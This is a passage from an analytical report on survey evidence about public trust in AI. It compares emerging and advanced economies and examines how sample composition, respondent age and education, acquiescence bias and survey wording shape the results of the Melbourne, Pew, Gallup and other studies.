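Spence says conversations about AI in advanced economies turn immediately to automation and job losses. People in emerging economies worry about automation too, he says, but they expect AI to help workers more often than it replaces them. Office workers in rich countries may distrust AI because they feel they have the most to lose.

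The Melbourne survey supports this only in part. Among employees, 39 percent in emerging economies think AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, compared with 23 percent in advanced economies. But those in emerging economies are also more likely to think AI could do key parts of their own work (53 percent to 35) and to worry about being left behind if they do not use it (56 percent to 42).

People in emerging economies also report more job losses from AI. Among those with experience of AI, 46 percent in emerging economies report job losses, compared with 34 percent in advanced economies. Among all respondents, the figures are about 22 and 11 percent, a larger relative difference because experience of AI is more common in emerging economies. Job loss is the greatest or joint greatest concern about AI in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which are all among the seven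 most trusting countries in the survey.

So fear of losing jobs does not by itself make a country distrustful. Trust may also depend on whether people expect new jobs to replace the old ones, although even in emerging economies most employees do not say they expect a net gain. The young adults in the Barford survey were broadly positive about AI's role in their working lives, but between 32 and 50 percent in each country were concerned about its effect on their future income.

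### Whether the trust is warranted

Gillespie and colleagues defend the attitudes of both groups. They call low trust in advanced economies "appropriate rational caution", given current regulation and people's limited knowledge of AI. They also argue that high trust in emerging economies is not blind optimism, because people there see and experience about as much harm from AI as people elsewhere but benefit more from it.

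It is hard to accept both defences in full. If weak regulation makes caution sensible in Germany, it should also make caution sensible in Nigeria, unless the benefits in Nigeria are large enough to justify the extra risk. They may be, but the survey relies on people's own reports of benefits, which their trust in AI may have influenced. Large benefits also do not make an AI system's answers more accurate.

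The answers may be less accurate for some users in lower-income countries. A student in Zimbabwe told the Barford team that developers train AI tools on major world languages, "unlike Shona", which about 14 million people speak. A Ugandan said that AI could barely handle the spelling and grammar of Luganda, her country's most widely spoken indigenous language. Frequent users in that survey were also more worried about AI than others, and daily users worried most about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Their worries contrast with the high confidence in technology companies that the Melbourne survey found.

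The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, doubts that emerging economies are ready for AI. Its paper *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?* compares optimism about AI products with the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and legal frameworks. Emerging and developing economies are more optimistic than advanced ones but less prepared. CSIS has some reason to emphasize this gap, because it presents the gap as an opportunity for American partnerships and exports. Weak legal frameworks are more relevant to trust than poor infrastructure, which does not make a chatbot untrustworthy, because people in emerging economies are more likely to believe that existing laws make AI safe.

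Gillespie and colleagues warn that high trust can lead to complacency. In their model of AI use at work, employees who trusted AI more were less likely to check its output and consider its limitations (path coefficient −0.24), after allowing for their AI literacy and the benefits they had seen. Employees with higher AI literacy were more likely to do so (0.41). Trust and self-reported AI literacy are both higher in emerging economies, so the model alone cannot show whether workers there check AI's output more or less than workers elsewhere.

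## Whether the divide comes from who answered and how

Respondents to the Melbourne survey in emerging economies were younger than those in advanced ones. They were also unusually well educated for their countries, and may have been more inclined to answer any question favourably. Each of these differences could widen the divide in trust, or even create it.

### Younger respondents

The average respondent was 41 in the emerging economies and 48 in the advanced ones, judging from the country averages that Gillespie and colleagues publish. Across the survey, 51 percent of people aged 18 to 34 are willing to trust AI, compared with 38 percent of those aged 55 and over. That 13-point difference is smaller than the 18-point divide in trust between the two groups of economies. On these figures, age could not explain the whole divide even if everyone in the emerging group were under 35 and everyone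 in the advanced group were 55 or over.

The team also estimated how countries would differ if their samples had the same mix of ages and education levels. They report that the differences remained statistically significant and large enough to matter, but they give no adjusted percentages, so the gap may have narrowed.

Controlling for education can only rebalance the people who answered, so it cannot supply the views of villagers without internet access if the sample contains none. It also treats a degree as equivalent in every country, although graduates are a small elite in some and close to half of adults in others.

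The check left out income, which has one of the strongest links to trust in the survey. Respondents placed their household on a ten-step income scale. Of those on the top three steps, 69 percent trust AI, compared with 45 percent in the middle and 32 percent on the bottom three. The 37-point gap between top and bottom is twice the gap between emerging and advanced economies.

Age is also partly a real explanation. Nigeria's population is much younger than Germany's, so if young people trust AI more, Nigerians may well trust it more overall. But young people can also be more worried about some of AI's effects. In Pew's 2026 survey, adults under 35 in India, Indonesia and Malaysia, as well as in Canada, France and Sweden, were more afraid than older people that AI would take jobs, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

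### People the panels miss

University graduates make up 87 percent of the Indian sample and 78 percent of the Nigerian one, but 31 percent of the German one. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies contain too many graduates, while those in most advanced economies roughly match the population. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more likely to live in urban areas than their compatriots.

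Ipsos similarly warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil, India, South Africa and Türkiye are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. It advises readers to treat the results as the views of the more "connected" part of the population.

In the Melbourne survey, 52 percent of graduates trust AI, compared with 39 percent of non-graduates. The table shows averages calculated from the published country figures.

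| Group | Graduates in the sample | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six high-trust emerging economies | 80% | 70% |
| Other 11 emerging economies | 47% | 50% |
| 30 advanced economies | 47% | 39% |

The six countries with the strongest enthusiasm for AI have, as a group, the most lopsided samples. Yet the samples from the other eleven emerging economies have the same share of graduates as those from the advanced economies, and trust is still 11 points higher. That comparison is not entirely fair, because a sample with 47 percent graduates is much less representative of Brazil or South Africa than of Canada. However, a highly educated sample does not always have high levels of trust. In South Korea, 73 percent of respondents are graduates, but only 44 percent of respondents trust AI.

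The high share of graduates in India's sample could have raised its trust figure by about 9 points. Overall trust in the sample was 76 percent, and 87 percent of respondents were graduates. Suppose that only 15 percent of Indian adults are graduates, and that trust in India is 13 points higher among graduates than among other people, as it is in the survey as a whole. Then about 78 percent of graduates and 65 percent of others would trust AI, which gives about 67 percent for all Indian adults.

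The correction would therefore lower India's figure by 9 points, leaving it 28 points above the average for advanced economies. India would fall to that average only if its graduates were about 51 points more trusting than other Indians. Across all 17 emerging economies, graduates make up an average of 59 percent of the samples. If their true share is 20 percent, the same correction reduces the 18-point divide by about 5 points.

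Either correction could be too large or too small. The 13-point difference arises partly because many of the graduates surveyed live in high-trust countries such as India, and the difference within India may be smaller. But Indians without a degree who join an online panel are probably keener on technology than those who never go online, which would make the correction too small. Income could matter more than education, but the team does not publish the income mix of each country's sample.

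### A readiness to agree

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (Anne-Wil Harzing, 2006) compared students' answers in 26 countries and found that the habit varied with national culture. Acquiescence was stronger in countries where people accept large differences in power and put the group before the individual, a description that fits many emerging economies.

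The Melbourne team's quality checks would not have removed someone who read every question carefully and agreed with nearly all of them, because that person would have passed the attention checks.

Acquiescence does not explain the whole divide. It would also lead people in emerging economies to agree more with negative statements about AI and choose higher answers on questions about its dangers, but they are less likely than people in advanced economies to be worried about AI and are no more concerned about its risks.

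Indians are a particularly clear example of respondents who did not simply agree with every statement. While 73 percent agreed that the present safeguards are adequate, only 48 percent agreed that AI needs regulation, the lowest share of the 47 countries and far below Finland's 86 percent.

The trust questions ask how willing people are to rely on AI, while the questions on perceived trustworthiness ask whether they agree with statements. This offers another test, because acquiescence should widen the gap on perceived trustworthiness. But that gap is 17 points, compared with 18 for trust.

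Acquiescence may still explain part of the divide. In emerging economies, 38 percent of people agreed that there is too much regulation of AI, compared with 20 percent in advanced ones. In the UAE, a majority agreed that there is too much regulation and 57 percent agreed that regulation is needed, so at least 7 percent must have agreed with both.

Comparing favourable questions with unfavourable ones gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that people in emerging economies tend to choose higher answers, which adds the same number of points to every question, and that their real attitudes raise favourable answers and lower unfavourable ones by equal amounts. Emerging economies score 21 points higher than advanced ones on optimism and 8 points lower on worry, so the habit would account for 6.5 points of the optimism gap and real attitudes for 14.5. They score 11 points higher on expected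 benefits and 1 point lower on concern about risks, so the habit would account for 5 points of the benefits gap and real attitudes for 6.

The second assumption is doubtful because many people are both optimistic and worried. Still, the estimate suggests that response habits could inflate the gaps by several points but are unlikely to be the whole cause.

### Pew's surveys of people on and offline

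*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries that began in January 2025, as the Melbourne survey was ending. Pew interviewed people in person in ten countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, and by telephone in 13 others, including Germany, Japan and South Korea. In Australia and the United States, it used panels recruited by random sampling, so the survey did not rely on volunteers from online panels in any country.

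The two surveys give very different pictures of the same countries.

| Country | Pew's method | Heard a lot about AI (Pew) | Heard at least a little (Pew) | Use AI regularly (Melbourne) | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Trust AI (Melbourne) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | In person | 14% | 46% | 92% | 19% | 76% |
| Nigeria | In person | 17% | 61% | 92% | 24% | 79% |
| Brazil | In person | 22% | 69% | 82% | 48% | 55% |
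| South Korea | Telephone | 21% | 78% | 61% | 16% | 44% |
| Japan | Telephone | 53% | 89% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Germany | Telephone | 51% | 96% | 51% | 29% | 32% |

Fewer than half of Indian adults told Pew that they had heard even a little about AI. Some people may use a chatbot without knowing that it is AI, but it is hard to see how 92 percent of Indians could be using AI intentionally, so the Melbourne figure applies to a well-connected minority.

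The two surveys even found opposite patterns in knowledge of AI. Pew found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between awareness and national income per person. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies said they knew more.

It is also unclear what "trust in AI" means where many people have never heard of AI. If those who have heard of it trust it at the rate in the Melbourne survey, and nobody else counts as trusting it, then about 35 percent of all Indian adults would trust AI, compared with 31 percent of Germans. Among people who have heard of AI, Indians would still be far more trusting.

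Pew did not ask about trust in AI itself, but it did ask whether people were more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. The two surveys have 23 countries in common, and in those countries the Melbourne gap in trust is 19 points. Pew's averages for the same countries hardly differ. In the emerging economies, 32 percent of people are mainly concerned, compared with 37 percent in the advanced ones, and 16 percent are mainly excited in both groups. Leaving out people who gave no answer brings the shares who are mainly concerned even closer, to 36 and 38 percent. (All these averages are calculations from the published country figures.)

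The Melbourne survey, by contrast, found a 23-point gap in excitement. Sampling is one likely reason for the difference, since Poushter and colleagues found more excitement among people who are online almost constantly and more concern among those with less education. Another is the wording, since Pew made people weigh excitement against concern, while the Melbourne survey asked about each separately. Anyone who felt a great deal of both probably chose "equally" in Pew's survey, the answer given by 39 percent of Indians.

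One of the Melbourne findings holds up in Pew's survey. In the Melbourne model, confidence in institutions was the best predictor of trust in AI, and 89 percent of Indians told Pew that they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. At least 43 percent of Indian adults must have expressed that trust without saying they had heard of AI. Their answer probably reflects trust in their government more than any view of the technology.

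Pew's next survey, in early 2026, covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. Silver, Wike and colleagues (2026) report in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. Southern (2026) reports in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in these countries are also more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. So a divide in concern also exists outside online panels.

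Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, links the fear of job losses to awareness of AI, according to The News International. People in richer countries have heard more about AI, and people who have heard more are more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs. If awareness causes the fear, the divide could shrink as news of AI spreads in middle-income countries. But awareness cannot fully explain the divide, because Japan has the highest awareness in Pew's 2025 survey and below-average concern.

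Questions about particular uses of AI can reverse the expected pattern. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries by the International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of research institutions. The survey asked about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. People in the Philippines, an emerging economy, were the most concerned about all three, while people in Japan and South Korea were comparatively comfortable with the cars and the surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in answers, and the rest was between people in the same country.

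### Gallup's questions to people who know of AI

Gallup's 2026 survey seems to show more favourable views of AI than Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. However, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high worry in Western countries.

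Gallup, which ran the survey in partnership with Microsoft, asked only people who had heard of AI about their attitudes to it. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that the survey was designed for more than 140 countries, including many where few people use AI yet. Asking people about a technology they have never heard of would produce meaningless answers. In 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, Gallup found that people who knew of AI but did not use it could often give reasoned opinions.

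Leaving out people who don't know of AI is sensible, but it affects comparisons between countries. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60 percent of adults who know of AI expect it to improve their lives. If 95 percent of adults know of AI in one country and 50 percent in the other, those who expect this make up 57 percent of all adults in the first and 30 percent in the second. People who know of AI also tend to be younger, more educated and online more often, so leaving out everyone else has some of the same effect as using an online panel.

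The form of the questions may also explain why Gallup found more optimism than Pew. Gallup tried asking people whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, but many refused to choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asked about each emotion separately, as the Melbourne team had done.

### Measured use

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates AI use from data on the use of Microsoft's software rather than from survey answers, and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. It estimates that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the "Global South". These groups do not match the IMF's exactly, but the order is the reverse of the one in the Melbourne survey, where people in emerging economies reported more use.

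The two sources match more closely for countries where nearly everyone is online. The UAE came first in Microsoft's ranking, at 64 percent, followed by Singapore at 61 percent and Norway at 46 percent. In the Melbourne survey, the UAE was one of the heaviest users of AI, and Singapore and Norway were among the heaviest in the advanced group.

In its *Economic Index* report of September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of the use of its chatbot, Claude, with the country's share of the world's working-age population. Israel's share of use was about seven times its share of population, and Singapore's was more than four times. India's was about a quarter of its share of population, and Nigeria's was a fifth. Use of Claude is a poor measure of overall AI use, since many people in poorer countries may prefer free rivals, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

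India still ranked second in the world for total use of Claude, behind the United States. Even a small fraction of its population is a large number of people, so a survey company can easily find a thousand Indians who use AI regularly.
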